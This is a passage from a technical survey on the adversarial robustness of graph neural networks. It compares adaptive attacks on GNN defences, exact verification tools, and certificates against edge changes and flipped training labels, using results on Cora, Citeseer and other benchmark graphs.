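To summarise all global budgets in one number, they measured the area between a model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of an MLP, up to the budget where the two meet. A score of 0% means the model is no better than the MLP, and 100% means perfect accuracy. For local attacks, they used the whole area under the curve.

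Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% is a relative drop in the area, not a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy.

The ranking of the defences also changed. Under the strongest global attacks, almost half of them did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about level with it. GRAND and Soft Median GDC kept some advantage in certain settings, though less than their original papers reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML.

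Mujkanovic and colleagues found another reversal on arXiv, a citation graph with about 170,000 papers. Cosine-GCN, a version of Jaccard-GCN for continuous features, was somewhat more accurate than the GCN under a non-adaptive attack but slightly less accurate under an adaptive one. This experiment used only one random seed.

Different defences were weak against different changes. The best attacks on SVD-GCN linked nodes that already had many neighbours, while those on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features. Attacks on GNNGuard and Soft Median GDC also deleted more edges than attacks on the other models, although they still mostly added edges. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the graph altered to attack a particular defence harmed it more than any graph altered to attack another model. A ranking based on a single altered graph therefore depends heavily on which model that graph was altered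 to attack.

### The collapse of SVD-GCN

In Geisler et al.'s 2020 study, SVD-GCN resisted far more Nettack attacks than the plain GCN but had the lowest AC. It also did well under newer transfer attacks. In their 2021 study, Geisler et al. changed 10% of the edges in Cora ML with four methods. SVD-GCN's accuracy ranged from 71.9% to 75.5%, and the plain GCN's from 62.2% to 66.2%.

Mujkanovic and colleagues then designed an attack around the low-rank approximation. The gradients of this step are very unstable, so they replaced it with a simpler estimate. If A is the clean adjacency matrix, δA the attacker's changes and LRA the low-rank approximation, they assume

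$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ii} + P_{jj})$$

Here ∘ multiplies matching entries, and P projects onto the connection patterns that the approximation keeps. The weight W estimates how much of a new edge between nodes i and j would remain after the approximation.

The approximation almost entirely removes most edges. The diagonal entries of P, one weight per node, add up to the number of patterns. With 50 patterns and 2,485 nodes, the average weight is only 0.02. Nettack does not account for these weights, so it uses its budget on edges that the approximation filters out. A few nodes with many neighbours have much higher weights, and edges between them remain largely intact.

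On Cora ML, this attack reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% in one global setting and 9% in the other. The budgets were 2.5% of the edges for poisoning and 5% for evasion, or roughly 130 and 250 changes. SVD-GCN did far worse than an MLP, which ignores the edges and classifies about 60% of the nodes correctly on this dataset. The first working version of the attack took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for the attack on Jaccard-GCN.

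The original evaluation of SVD-GCN also included an adaptive attack, but that attack did less damage, even though it could change the whole adjacency matrix by fractional amounts. Testing SVD-GCN on graphs altered to harm the other models would also have missed most of its weakness.

### Whether the certificate was right for the right reason

SVD-GCN's low AC before its collapse is only weak evidence that the certificate had revealed the weakness. The certificate covered at most two added edges and applied to the smoothed model, whereas the attack changed more than a hundred edges and harmed the base model.

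The two results also seem to have different causes. Random noise may lower AC by changing the strongest patterns, but Mujkanovic and colleagues found that these patterns kept roughly the same direction under their attack, which added edges that fitted them. SVD-GCN also had a poor certificate with deletion-only noise, whereas the attack mostly added edges. Both results could still arise because SVD-GCN relies on a few patterns, so a change to any of them affects many nodes at once. Certifying and attacking versions of SVD-GCN that keep different numbers of patterns would test this.

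The other defences partly support the certified ranking. Jaccard-GCN and RGCN both had a lower AC than the plain GCN on Cora ML, and neither is among the defences that kept an advantage under adaptive attacks. Soft Median GDC had a high AC and kept its advantage. The table compares transfer and adaptive attacks on this defence directly, using the 2021 results of Geisler and colleagues. It gives accuracy in percent on Cora ML after PR-BCD changed 5% or 10% of the edges. The AC for GDC is from the 2020 study, which used the same certification setup.

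| Model | AC | Transfer, 5% | Adaptive, 5% | Transfer, 10% | Adaptive, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Median GDC | 5.70 | 77.7 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| GDC | 1.98 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 67.4 | 64.5 |
| GCN | 1.84 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 |

The adaptive attack roughly halved Soft Median GDC's lead over the GCN, from 6.4 to 3.1 points at the smaller budget and from 10.7 to 5.5 at the larger one. The GCN's accuracy hardly changed, because the transfer attack already came from a GCN. The ranking of the three models stayed the same and matches their ranking by AC.

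However, AC did not show how badly each defence would fail. Jaccard-GCN's AC of 0.86 was almost the same as SVD-GCN's 0.84, yet Mujkanovic and colleagues describe only SVD-GCN as catastrophically broken. Geisler and colleagues didn't certify ProGNN, GNNGuard or GRAND, so the comparison covers only four of the seven defences. Three low scores and one high one are too few to establish that AC generally predicts the results of adaptive attacks.

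### A search without gradients

PR-BCD, the gradient attack in the table above, adjusts the probability of an edge change for each node pair in a random block, then replaces the least promising pairs with newly drawn ones. At the end, it samples the actual edge changes from these probabilities. Storing only a block takes much less memory than storing every pair. Geisler and colleagues attacked a GCN on arXiv with about 4 GB, and they estimate that an ordinary PGD attack would need about 1 TB.

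Gradients can still mislead an attacker, because they describe a tiny change to one edge while the attacker has to add or delete whole edges, often several together. Two changes that each increase the loss may reduce it when combined. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, avoid this problem with an evolutionary search:

1. Start with a population of random candidates, each a list of edge changes within the budget.
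2. Apply each candidate to the graph, run the model and record its accuracy.
3. Keep the candidates that lower accuracy most, and combine parts of their lists into new candidates.
4. Randomly replace some of the changes, concentrating on nodes that the model still classifies correctly, and repeat from step 2.

The search needs only the model's predictions, so it takes any defence into account. Most of its advantage over a simpler evolutionary search comes from using accuracy as the objective. With a budget of 5% on Cora ML, the simpler search left a GCN with 78.9% accuracy. Using accuracy as the objective lowered this to 54.0%, and improving the random changes lowered it to 53.0%.

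Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked models after training, with the test nodes absent from the training graph. The attacked nodes made up 10% of the graph, and the budget was a percentage of their edges, so a 5% budget on Cora ML allowed only about 75 changes. With that budget, EvA made the GCN misclassify roughly 80 more nodes, about twice as many as PR-BCD did.

The table gives accuracy on Cora ML with a budget of 15%, with the spread over five data splits.

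| Model | PR-BCD | EvA | Further drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 55.4 ± 1.6 | 44.8 ± 2.0 | 10.7 |
| GPR-GNN | 53.2 ± 5.2 | 37.0 ± 9.8 | 16.2 |
| GCN | 52.7 ± 2.1 | 37.7 ± 2.7 | 15.0 |
| GAT | 39.9 ± 6.8 | 9.4 ± 6.8 | 30.5 |

GPR-GNN and GCN change places, but the difference between them is much smaller than the spread. The same is true on Pubmed with a budget of 10%, where APPNP has 57.2% accuracy to GPR-GNN's 56.2% under PR-BCD, but 47.0% to 51.5% under EvA. These results are therefore weak evidence that EvA changes the order, but much better evidence that PR-BCD overestimates some models' robustness more than others', since EvA lowered GAT's accuracy by almost three times as much as APPNP's.

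A stronger attack can also widen a defence's lead over an undefended model. With a budget of 10% on Cora ML, one form of adversarial training put GPR-GNN 9.0 points ahead of the ordinary version under PR-BCD and 14.4 points ahead under EvA. The Soft Median defence also held up fairly well under EvA, becoming less accurate than an MLP only at budgets of at least 20%, compared with about 5% for many other models.

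PR-BCD did better than EvA when the attacks could change only one edge near a single target. On arXiv with a 1% budget, plain EvA was also slightly weaker, leaving 66.9% accuracy compared with 66.3% for PR-BCD. Attacking small groups of nodes one after another lowered EvA's figure to 61.1%.

### Attacks on the certified score

EvA can also reduce the number of nodes with certificates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues set its objective to the certified ratio, which is the share of nodes with a certificate, whether or not their predictions are correct. They attacked an adversarially trained GPR-GNN, smoothed with the usual mixed noise, on Cora ML and required each certificate to cover three deletions and no additions.

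To save computation, they used few noisy copies during the search and redrew the noise only for the edges the attacker had changed. They then certified the final altered graph with the full procedure. With a 5% budget, certified accuracy fell below the MLP's accuracy, while the smoothed model's accuracy stayed about the same.

This is possible because a certificate needs a much larger majority than a prediction does. In the two-class form, certifying three deletions requires 96.8% of the votes. If an attack lowers a node's share from 98% to 95%, the smoothed model still predicts the same class, but the node loses its certificate for three deletions. Checking only accuracy on labelled nodes would not reveal this loss.

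The attack doesn't make any certificate false, because the clean graph's certificates guaranteed predictions against three deletions, not dozens of other changes. But a certified score describes only the graph on which it was computed. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked the certificates of only one architecture, so it isn't known whether such an attack would change how several models rank.

EvA could also use a smoothed model's accuracy as its objective. That would give both a certified score and an attacked score for the same classifier, which neither Geisler et al.'s 2020 study nor Zhu et al.'s provides.

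### Evaluations from 2026

Defences that had done less well under adaptive attacks performed well in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. With one edge change per target on three homophilous graphs, GNNGuard was the best defence, misclassifying only 5.0% of the targets in evasion and 5.9% in poisoning, averaged over seven attacks. GRAND came second. Ngo and colleagues left out attacks that target a defence's core mechanism because they wanted to model attackers who don't know which defence they face.

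That is a reasonable aim, and Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that it makes transfer attacks relevant to security. But a ranking under such attacks estimates protection against uninformed attackers, whereas a certified ranking concerns the worst case, so the two could differ even if both were exact.

The benchmark also shows how much an attack's strength depends on the model it targets. Ngo and colleagues included an attack that chooses edges from node degrees and features without using any model. On homophilous graphs, it was on average the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models, but it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion settings against defended models.

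In the same benchmark, PR-BCD with a GCN as its substitute beat Nettack in 10 of 15 settings when the target was also a GCN. Against the other three undefended architectures, it did not beat even a simple one-step gradient attack in evasion. However, computing PR-BCD directly on the defended model made only a marginal difference. This suggests that an attacker often has to work around the steps that make a defence's gradients useless, as well as follow those gradients.

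*RGDM* (2026) defends a GNN by adding synthetic graph structures to its training data. In one variant of its separate adaptive test, the attacker uses Metattack with a budget of 25% to change the training graph after the defence has added these structures. The defence still brought a statistically significant improvement on every dataset, though the paper notes that this isn't a certificate against arbitrary attacks. This variant also doesn't test whether an attacker could mislead the generator, because the defence generates its structures before the attack starts.

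### Whether stronger attacks settle the order

Attacked accuracy is an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy. Stronger attacks tighten this bound, but they can make the ranking of models less accurate. Suppose two models have worst-case accuracies of 50% and 40%, and a first attack lowers their accuracies to 60% and 55%, which ranks them correctly. If someone then develops a better attack for the first model only and lowers its accuracy to 52%, the first model ranks below the second, although it is still more robust.

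Attacking every model with the same method doesn't guarantee equally tight bounds either. Geisler and colleagues (2021) compared PR-BCD with GR-BCD, a greedy version, by attacking each model directly. With 10% of Cora ML's edges changed, GR-BCD was slightly stronger against the GCN, leaving 61.9% accuracy compared with 63.5% under PR-BCD. It was much weaker against Soft Median GDC, leaving 74.9% compared with 69.0%. Soft Median GDC's lead over the GCN was therefore 13.0 points under GR-BCD and 5.5 under PR-BCD. Using each model's lower accuracy from the two attacks gives a lead of 7.1 points.

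Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they compare only upper bounds on robustness. They think the bound for the GCN is probably tighter than those for the defences, because many researchers have developed attacks specifically for GCNs. If they are right, a defence that scores clearly below the GCN is less robust, since its true accuracy is probably further below its measured accuracy than the GCN's is. A defence that seems better than the GCN might lose its lead under a better attack.

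EvA casts some doubt on that assumption. With a budget of 10% on Cora ML, it lowered a GCN's accuracy to 42.0%, compared with 58.5% under PR-BCD, so much stronger attacks than the gradient ones were possible even against the GCN. Of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues chose, Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested only Soft Median, so the other six could still change rank relative to the GCN.

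A fairer comparison would test each model against the same general attacks and at least one attack designed for it, then keep the lowest accuracy at each budget. Giving the attacks more computation would also help show whether a bound is still falling. But a bound that has stopped falling isn't necessarily tight. On Pubmed, PR-BCD barely improved with more time and memory, while EvA found changes that were considerably more damaging.

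## Exact verification and certificates that use the model's structure

For each node, an exact verifier returns either a proof that no allowed change alters the prediction or an example of a change that does, so certified and attacked accuracy are equal. Exact results therefore give a single ranking of models for a given graph, budget and type of attack. That ranking can still differ for another graph or budget, so loose bounds can't explain every change in ranking.

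### A relaxation for feature changes

In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann came fairly close to exact answers for changes to the node features of a GCN. They simplified the problem by letting the attacker change a word by a fraction instead of adding or removing it, and by allowing a range of outputs from the network's nonlinear function, which normally sets negative values to zero. For example, if the function's inputs can range from −1 to 1, an input of 0 may produce any output from 0 to 0.5 instead of exactly 0. The relaxed attacker can do everything the real one can and more, so a prediction that survives the relaxed attacker is also stable against the real one.

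On three citation graphs, this method left at most 30% of the nodes with neither a proof nor a counterexample at any budget. That is sometimes enough to settle a comparison. On Citeseer, at most a third of an ordinary GCN's predictions were stable against 12 feature changes, but when Zügner and Günnemann trained the GCN to improve its certificates, they certified 76%. The training therefore did improve robustness, because even loose bounds show a gain when the upper bound for one model is below the lower bound for the other.

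However, the undecided share may vary from model to model. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* that architectures are difficult to compare with inexact certificates because the certificates' tightness varies.

### Encoding a network as constraints

An exact verifier keeps the network and the attacker as they are. Suppose a paper's lead over its closest rival class is 0.2, plus contributions of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.3 from three links. Each link gets a variable e, which is 1 if the attacker deletes the link and 0 otherwise. With a budget of r deletions, the verifier looks for values that satisfy

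$$0.2 + 0.8(1-e_1) + 0.6(1-e_2) - 0.3(1-e_3) \le 0, \qquad e_1+e_2+e_3 \le r$$

With one deletion, the lowest possible lead is 0.5, so no solution exists and the prediction is stable. With two deletions, the attacker can remove the first two links and reduce the lead to −0.1, and the solution e₁ = e₂ = 1 describes this attack.

A real GNN needs many more variables, one for every hidden value of every node that can influence the target. A general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which combine continuous and integer variables, then searches for a solution. The problem is NP-complete, so the search can take exponentially long.

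Hojny and colleagues published a verifier of this kind, SCIP-MPNN, in 2024. For node classification, it handles networks that sum over each node's neighbours and attackers who only delete edges. It also checks only one fixed rival class, which is easier than ruling out every other class.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) introduced GNNev, which also supports networks that take the mean or the maximum over neighbours, as well as edge additions and feature changes. GNNev first gives the solver only the last layer's constraints, with upper and lower bounds replacing the earlier layers' constraints. If these have no solution, the prediction is stable. Otherwise GNNev adds the previous layer's constraints and tries again, so it often avoids encoding the large outer neighbourhood.

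Liu and colleagues tested GNNev and SCIP-MPNN on three-layer networks with sum aggregation, using SCIP-MPNN's easier objective and a limit of five minutes per task. GNNev decided all 2,708 nodes of Cora at each of five deletion budgets from 1 to 50, in 5 to 8 seconds per node on average. SCIP-MPNN took about 14 seconds and left at most two nodes undecided. On Citeseer, both tools decided over 99% of the 3,312 nodes at every budget.

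Whole graphs are harder to verify because every node affects the result. On ENZYMES, a collection of 600 protein graphs with 33 nodes on average, GNNev decided only 152 graphs for five deletions and SCIP-MPNN decided 35.

Liu and colleagues also applied GNNev to two fraud-detection graphs, Amazon with 11,944 nodes and Yelp with 45,954. They verified 1,000 nodes from each, chosen only from those with at most 200 other nodes within three links, so the results provide little evidence about the best-connected nodes.

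The gap between the verified attacker and empirical attacks is larger in the tests with edge additions. For each node, Liu and colleagues drew one random missing link pointing to it, and the attacker could add only these links. On Cora, they make up about one in 2,700 of the possible additions. GNNev decided every such task on Cora, but for a much weaker attacker than Nettack, which can search all the missing links. Liu and colleagues warn that allowing more candidate links can slow verification considerably.

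### Verification without a general-purpose solver

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replaced the general-purpose solver with quick tests that may fail to reach a decision. Their tool, RobLight, starts with every changeable edge open, meaning that it may be present or absent, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Leave the open edges as they are in the clean graph and run the network. If the prediction has changed, this graph is a counterexample.
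2. Compute upper and lower bounds on the class scores for all ways of settling the open edges. If the predicted class always stays ahead, no counterexample exists in this branch.
3. Otherwise, choose an open edge, preferably close to the target, and repeat the tests once with the edge present and once with it absent. Departing from the clean graph uses up one unit of budget.

A small example shows why settling an edge helps. Suppose that two hidden values are both 1 if an edge is present and both 0 if it is absent, and that the lead is 0.5 plus the first value minus the second. The true lead is always 0.5, but bounds computed separately for each value allow the first to be 0 while the second is 1. That gives a lead of −0.5, which leaves the case undecided. Once RobLight settles the edge as present in one branch and absent in the other, the lead is exactly 0.5 in both, which completes the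 proof.

Lu and colleagues compared the three tools on four-layer networks with sum aggregation. The table covers budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions for every node, with one fixed rival class and a five-minute limit per task. Each tool's average time includes only the tasks it solved.

| Verifier | Cora: solved of 10,832 | Cora: average seconds | Citeseer: solved of 13,248 | Citeseer: average seconds |
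|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobLight | 10,804 | 0.50 | 13,221 | 0.21 |
| SCIP-MPNN | 8,912 | 53.6 | 12,935 | 13.1 |
| GNNev | 7,509 | 27.1 | 12,193 | 14.7 |

Even an exact score depends on the choice of objective. RobLight proved 84% of the Cora tasks stable when it considered one fixed rival class, and 63% when it had to rule out every rival class.

The number of changeable edges also limits RobLight. With sum aggregation on Cora, it needed an average of about 2^(0.29(n+1)) rounds of tests for n changeable edges. At that rate, 30 edges take about 500 rounds, while a complete search would visit a billion graphs, but 100 edges would take more than 600 million rounds. The node-classification experiments therefore used only deletions, although the tool also supports additions.

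### Exact rankings for edge deletions

RobLight can also compute a node's exact radius, the largest number of deletions that can never change its prediction. Lu and colleagues computed it for five graphs and three kinds of aggregation. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin are small graphs in which links are little help in predicting a node's class. The table shows how many nodes have a prediction that a single deletion can change and, in brackets, how many nodes RobLight couldn't finish within ten minutes.

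| Graph | Nodes | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 580 (23) | 526 (88) | 535 (8) |
| Citeseer | 3,312 | 493 (31) | 507 (50) | 536 (26) |
| Cornell | 183 | 71 (0) | 69 (1) | 51 (0) |
| Texas | 183 | 68 (0) | 26 (8) | 54 (3) |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 53 (11) | 45 (21) | 63 (8) |

The network with mean aggregation has fewer vulnerable nodes than the one with sum aggregation on Cora, but more on Citeseer. The nodes whose verification didn't finish can't reverse either result. On Cora, the mean network would have 543 vulnerable nodes even if all its unfinished nodes were vulnerable, while the sum network has at least 580. The network with maximum aggregation is clearly the most stable on Texas, and the mean network is clearly the most stable on Cornell.

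The order can also depend on the budget. On Cora, the sum network is less stable than the mean network against one deletion but more stable against many. At the largest budget, 1,442 of the sum network's predictions are stable, compared with between 1,418 and 1,426 of the mean network's.

These differences are small, and each column describes only one trained network per graph. Retraining might change them, so the table ranks particular networks rather than kinds of aggregation. With three-layer networks, Liu and colleagues found mean aggregation significantly less robust than the other two on both Cora and Citeseer.

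Neither study tested SVD-GCN, GPR-GNN or Soft Medoid, the models involved in the largest disagreements in the earlier comparisons. Exact results so far show that a ranking can change without any looseness, but they don't show how much of those disagreements looseness caused.

### Exact certificates against flipped labels

Sabanayagam and colleagues compared more architectures under a different threat, in which the attacker flips some of the training labels and leaves the graph unchanged. A certificate must then cover the training process, because changing the labels changes the trained network.

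They solve this problem by assuming that the network's layers are infinitely wide. For such a network, a fixed number Q for each pair of nodes describes how strongly training on one affects the prediction for the other:

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_i,\ \nabla_\theta f_j\rangle\big]$$

Here f is the network's output for a node, θ stands for the weights, and the average runs over random starting weights. These numbers form the neural tangent kernel. With a suitable training loss, the trained network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, that uses this kernel. For two classes, the prediction for node t is

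$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}\Big)$$

where y_i is the training label of node i, either 1 or −1, and α_i is the weight that training gives it. Flipping labels also changes the weights, but the best weights for any set of labels satisfy a known set of equations. Sabanayagam and colleagues rewrite these equations exactly as linear constraints with whole-number variables. A solver can then search over all allowed label flips and the training that follows each of them.

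The outputs of a real network of width w differ from this ideal by at most order ln w/√w, with probability approaching 1 as w grows. The bound's constants are unknown, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular network is wide enough. Rankings that are exact for the idealised networks are therefore only approximate for trained ones.

The method is also slow. Certifying one node took seconds to minutes on two-class versions of Cora-ML and Citeseer with about 1,240 nodes each. Finding the single worst set of flips for 50 nodes at once took 4.2 hours on average and, in rare cases, up to three days. With all seven classes of Cora-ML, the exact calculation was too slow to be practical.

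The next table gives the percentage of predictions that stay the same under the single set of flips that changes the most predictions. The graphs are synthetic, with 200 nodes, two classes and 20 training labels. SGC is a GCN without the nonlinear function, and GCN Skip-PC is a GCN with additional connections between layers.

| Model | 1 flip | 3 flips | 6 flips | 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
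| SGC | 93.5 | 82.3 | 27.6 | 1.2 |
| GCN Skip-PC | 90.6 | 68.1 | 29.3 | 2.1 |
| GCN | 85.7 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 2.9 |
| GraphSAGE | 85.5 | 48.6 | 31.3 | 4.3 |
| APPNP | 83.6 | 46.3 | 34.4 | 4.6 |
| MLP | 76.1 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 8.9 |

Among the eight models tested on these graphs, SGC's average rank falls from 1.0 at the weak budgets of one and two flips to 8.0 at the strong budget of ten, while the MLP rises from last place to first. Since both scores are exact, loose bounds did not contribute to this reversal.

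The 8.0 is less significant than it seems because it comes from a single budget, ten flips, at which every model keeps fewer than 10% of its predictions. Ten flips are also enough to remove one of the two classes from the training labels, and a model that still made the same predictions would hardly be learning from its labels. SGC is already behind the GCN at six flips, but its results vary by about 19 percentage points between samples.

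The two-class Citeseer graph gives better evidence of a reversal. The GCN keeps more of its predictions than the MLP with two flips (50.0% against 43.2%) but fewer with six (21.6% against 32.8%). The gap at six flips is 11 points, with standard deviations of about 4.

The ranking also changes from graph to graph. At the weak budgets, SGC ties with APPNP for first place on the two-class Cora-ML graph but has an average rank of 6.0 on Citeseer, where GCN Skip-PC comes first.

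One likely reason for the changes with budget is how much a model relies on a node's neighbours. On the two-class Cora-ML graph, Sabanayagam and colleagues varied this reliance within the GCN and within APPNP. Relying more on the graph improved robustness to flipped labels up to intermediate budgets and reduced it at stronger ones. Against false edges, unlike against a few flipped labels, relying less on the graph seems to help. APPNP did well there with a restart weight that makes it rely mostly on a node's own features.

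### One altered graph for all nodes

Most certificates treat each node separately, but a global attack must use the same altered graph against all nodes. Two invented models with three nodes show how much this difference matters when the attacker may change one edge. The table lists the only edge change that would alter each prediction.

| Model | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Stable, counted separately | Stable under one shared change |
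|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | edge a | edge b | edge c | 0 | 2 |
| B | edge a | edge a | none | 1 | 1 |

Every node of model A is vulnerable to some change, so its separate count is zero. But an attacker who makes one change can alter only one of A's predictions. In model B, the same change alters two predictions. B ranks first by the separate count, and A ranks first under the shared attack, although both counts are exact.

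*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certificate for an attack that shares one budget across all nodes. It relies on the fact that a GNN with k layers predicts a node's class only from nodes within k links. The method starts with an ordinary certificate for each node and calculates how an attacker could spread the budget over the graph to defeat as many of these certificates as possible.

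Suppose ten nodes have predictions certified against one change each, and their neighbourhoods don't overlap. Altering a prediction then takes at least two changes in that node's neighbourhood, so an attacker with six changes can alter at most three, and at least seven are certain to survive. Checking each node separately against all six changes would certify none of the ten, because all six could fall in any one neighbourhood.

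On Citeseer, this calculation raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. The result is still a lower bound because the individual certificates may be loose.

The method's calculation has to include every node and edge that could influence a prediction in any allowed graph. Added edges make the method harder to apply because they can bring distant nodes into a neighbourhood, so collective certificates presumably gain less against additions.

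Sabanayagam and colleagues computed both kinds of count exactly for flipped labels. The separate count certifies each node on its own, while the collective count applies the same set of flips to all nodes. With four of 20 labels flipped on the two-class Cora-ML graph, no GNN had any certified predictions under the separate count, but each of the GNNs compared had more than 40% certified under the collective count. With two flips, the best model was APPNP under the separate count and SGC under the collective count.

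### Intercepting an attacker's messages

Using a GNN's structure can also tighten a smoothing certificate. Scholten and colleagues calculate the probability that smoothing's random changes block an attacker's messages, a probability that sparsity-aware smoothing doesn't take into account.

Their attacker controls a few nodes and can change all of their features after training. The method randomly deletes edges and hides the features of whole nodes, then takes a majority vote. In any noisy copy where no message from the attacker's nodes reaches the target, the attacker has no influence on the vote. Let Δ be the probability that at least one message arrives. The attack can lower the top class's share by at most Δ and raise a rival's by at most Δ, so the prediction is stable if

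$$p_{\text{top}} - \Delta > p_{\text{rival}} + \Delta$$

For a single path of ℓ links from one attacker-controlled node, Δ is (1 − p_d)^ℓ (1 − p_a), where p_d is the probability of deleting an edge and p_a that of hiding a node's features. With p_d = 0.5 and p_a = 0.2, invented values for illustration, the results are:

| Position of the attacker's node | Δ | Lead needed in the vote |
|---|---|---|
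| One link away | 0.40 | 80 percentage points |
| Two links away, one path | 0.20 | 40 percentage points |
| Two links away, two separate paths | 0.35 | 70 percentage points |
| The target itself | 0.80 | Impossible to certify |

The guarantee therefore depends on the number of layers, which limits how far messages travel, and on the number of paths in the graph. Scholten and colleagues improved their certificates by removing edges, which left fewer paths to block. On Cora-ML, computation took 17 seconds, compared with up to 25 minutes for sparsity-aware smoothing.

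The method uses the structure of message passing, but Δ doesn't depend on how a layer weights the messages it receives. A convolution model such as GCN and an attention model such as GAT have the same Δ if they have the same number of layers and receive the same graph and noise. Their certificates can then differ only because their votes differ, as in ordinary smoothing.

The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who adds unknown edges, since each new edge can create paths that the calculation didn't include. A ranking based on these certificates describes robustness to changed features, not to the changed edges that Nettack tested in the earlier comparisons.

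## Comparisons with models that ignore the graph, and graphs with known correct answers

An MLP ignores the edges, so its clean, attacked and certified accuracy are equal at every edge budget. A GNN is therefore worth using against an attacker who can change r edges only if its worst-case accuracy is higher than the MLP's accuracy.

A certified accuracy above the MLP's proves that the GNN meets this standard, and an accuracy under attack below the MLP's proves that it doesn't.

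### The MLP under Nettack

Zhu and colleagues included an MLP, which ignores the citation links, in their Nettack experiments. It classified 64% of the targets correctly on Cora and 71% on Citeseer. After poisoning, the best undefended GNN, APPNP, reached 58.3% and 56.1%, so someone who expected this attack and had no defense would have done better with the MLP.

A smoothing certificate would also rank the MLP first. All noisy copies produce the same vote, so in the two-class form each correctly classified node adds the maximum of 24 to AC. The MLP's accuracy on Cora is about 65%, so its AC would be about 15.6, compared with 10.11 for APPNP. Adding the MLP to Zhu et al.'s eight models would raise the rank correlation between AC and accuracy under Nettack poisoning from 0.52 to 0.67 on both citation graphs. This is because the MLP comes first in both orders and leaves the other rank differences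 unchanged. The two scores would seem to agree better only because the comparison included a model that doesn't use the graph.

APPNP probably ranks first among the GNNs on both scores for a similar reason, since its high restart weight makes it behave much like an MLP. It still gained something from the links, because it stayed about 4 points above the MLP on the Cora targets when Nettack changed the graph after training.

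The MLP's accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Kipf and Welling's MLP reached 55.1% on Cora with 20 labels per class. In their 2026 paper on poisoning certificates, Gosch and colleagues trained one on labels for 30% of the nodes and measured 67.8%. Their clean accuracies, in percent, show how much a GNN can lose before the MLP overtakes it:

| Graph | MLP | GCN | GAT | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
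| Cora-ML | 74.0 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 85.1 |
| Citeseer | 70.4 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| Cora | 67.8 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 83.4 |
| Pubmed | 73.1 | 83.7 | 79.0 | 87.5 |

On Citeseer, the GCN and GAT were less accurate than the MLP even without an attack. The MLP had only eight hidden units and untuned settings, so a larger, tuned one might be a stronger baseline.

### How a vote over partitions gives a certificate

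A partition-and-vote certificate against poisoning uses k GNNs, each trained on its own group of edges, so that one edge change can alter at most one vote. A hash function assigns each edge to a group by turning its two endpoints into a fixed number. An edge's group must not depend on other edges, or a single change could move many edges to new groups. Training must also be deterministic, so that a model gives the same vote if its data hasn't changed.

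Suppose the winning class has n votes and a rival has m. In the worst case, r changes move r votes from the winner to the rival. The winner keeps its place if

$$n - r \ge m + r + t, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r \le \Big\lfloor \frac{n - m - t}{2} \Big\rfloor$$

Here t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose 100 models vote and ties go to the class with the lower number. Class 3 gets 58 votes, class 1 gets 22 and class 5 gets 20. Class 1 would win a tie with class 3, so the formula gives (58 − 22 − 1)/2 = 17.5, which rounds down to 17. Against class 5 it gives 19. The certificate uses the smaller value, so it covers 17 changes.

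| Votes moved from class 3 to class 1 | Class 3 | Class 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 22 | Class 3 |
| 17 | 41 | 39 | Class 3 |
| 18 | 40 | 40 | Class 1, by the tie rule |

The lead can't exceed k votes, so no prediction can have a certificate for more than k/2 changes. Even 100 MLPs, which no edge change can affect, would get a certificate for only 50 changes. Unlike the limit in randomized smoothing, this one rises if the user creates more groups, but each group then has fewer edges.

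Cora-ML has 7,981 links. Splitting them into 50 groups gives each model about 160 links, and splitting them into 800 gives each about ten. A GCN with no links is an MLP, so adding groups makes the voting models more like MLPs. Gosch and colleagues found that the ensemble became less accurate than an MLP at about 30 groups. Thirty groups can certify at most 15 changes, so plain splitting can't beat the MLP on this graph when an attacker can make more than 15.

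Splitting the training labels instead of the edges gives a certificate against flipped labels, but labels are scarce too. On Cora-ML, splitting 843 labels into 80 groups gives each model about ten labels for seven classes, and an ensemble of these GCNs had a clean accuracy of only about 40%. Image datasets are much easier to split. Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 1,000 models gives each model 50 images, and that ensemble has a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels.

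### AGNNCert and PGNNCert

Two certificates from 2025 use such votes against different attacks. *AGNNCert*, by Li and Wang, covers changes made after training. They train a single GNN on the graph and its subgraphs, then count its prediction on each subgraph as a vote. They warn that the certificate may be ineffective if an attacker has already poisoned the model.

In node classification, Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% against 200 changes. By the k/2 limit, this takes at least 400 subgraphs, which on Cora-ML would have about 20 links each. A certificate for 200 changes covers an attacker who deletes all of one paper's links and uses the remaining changes to link it to papers from a single wrong class. A prediction that stays the same under this attack can hardly depend on the paper's links.

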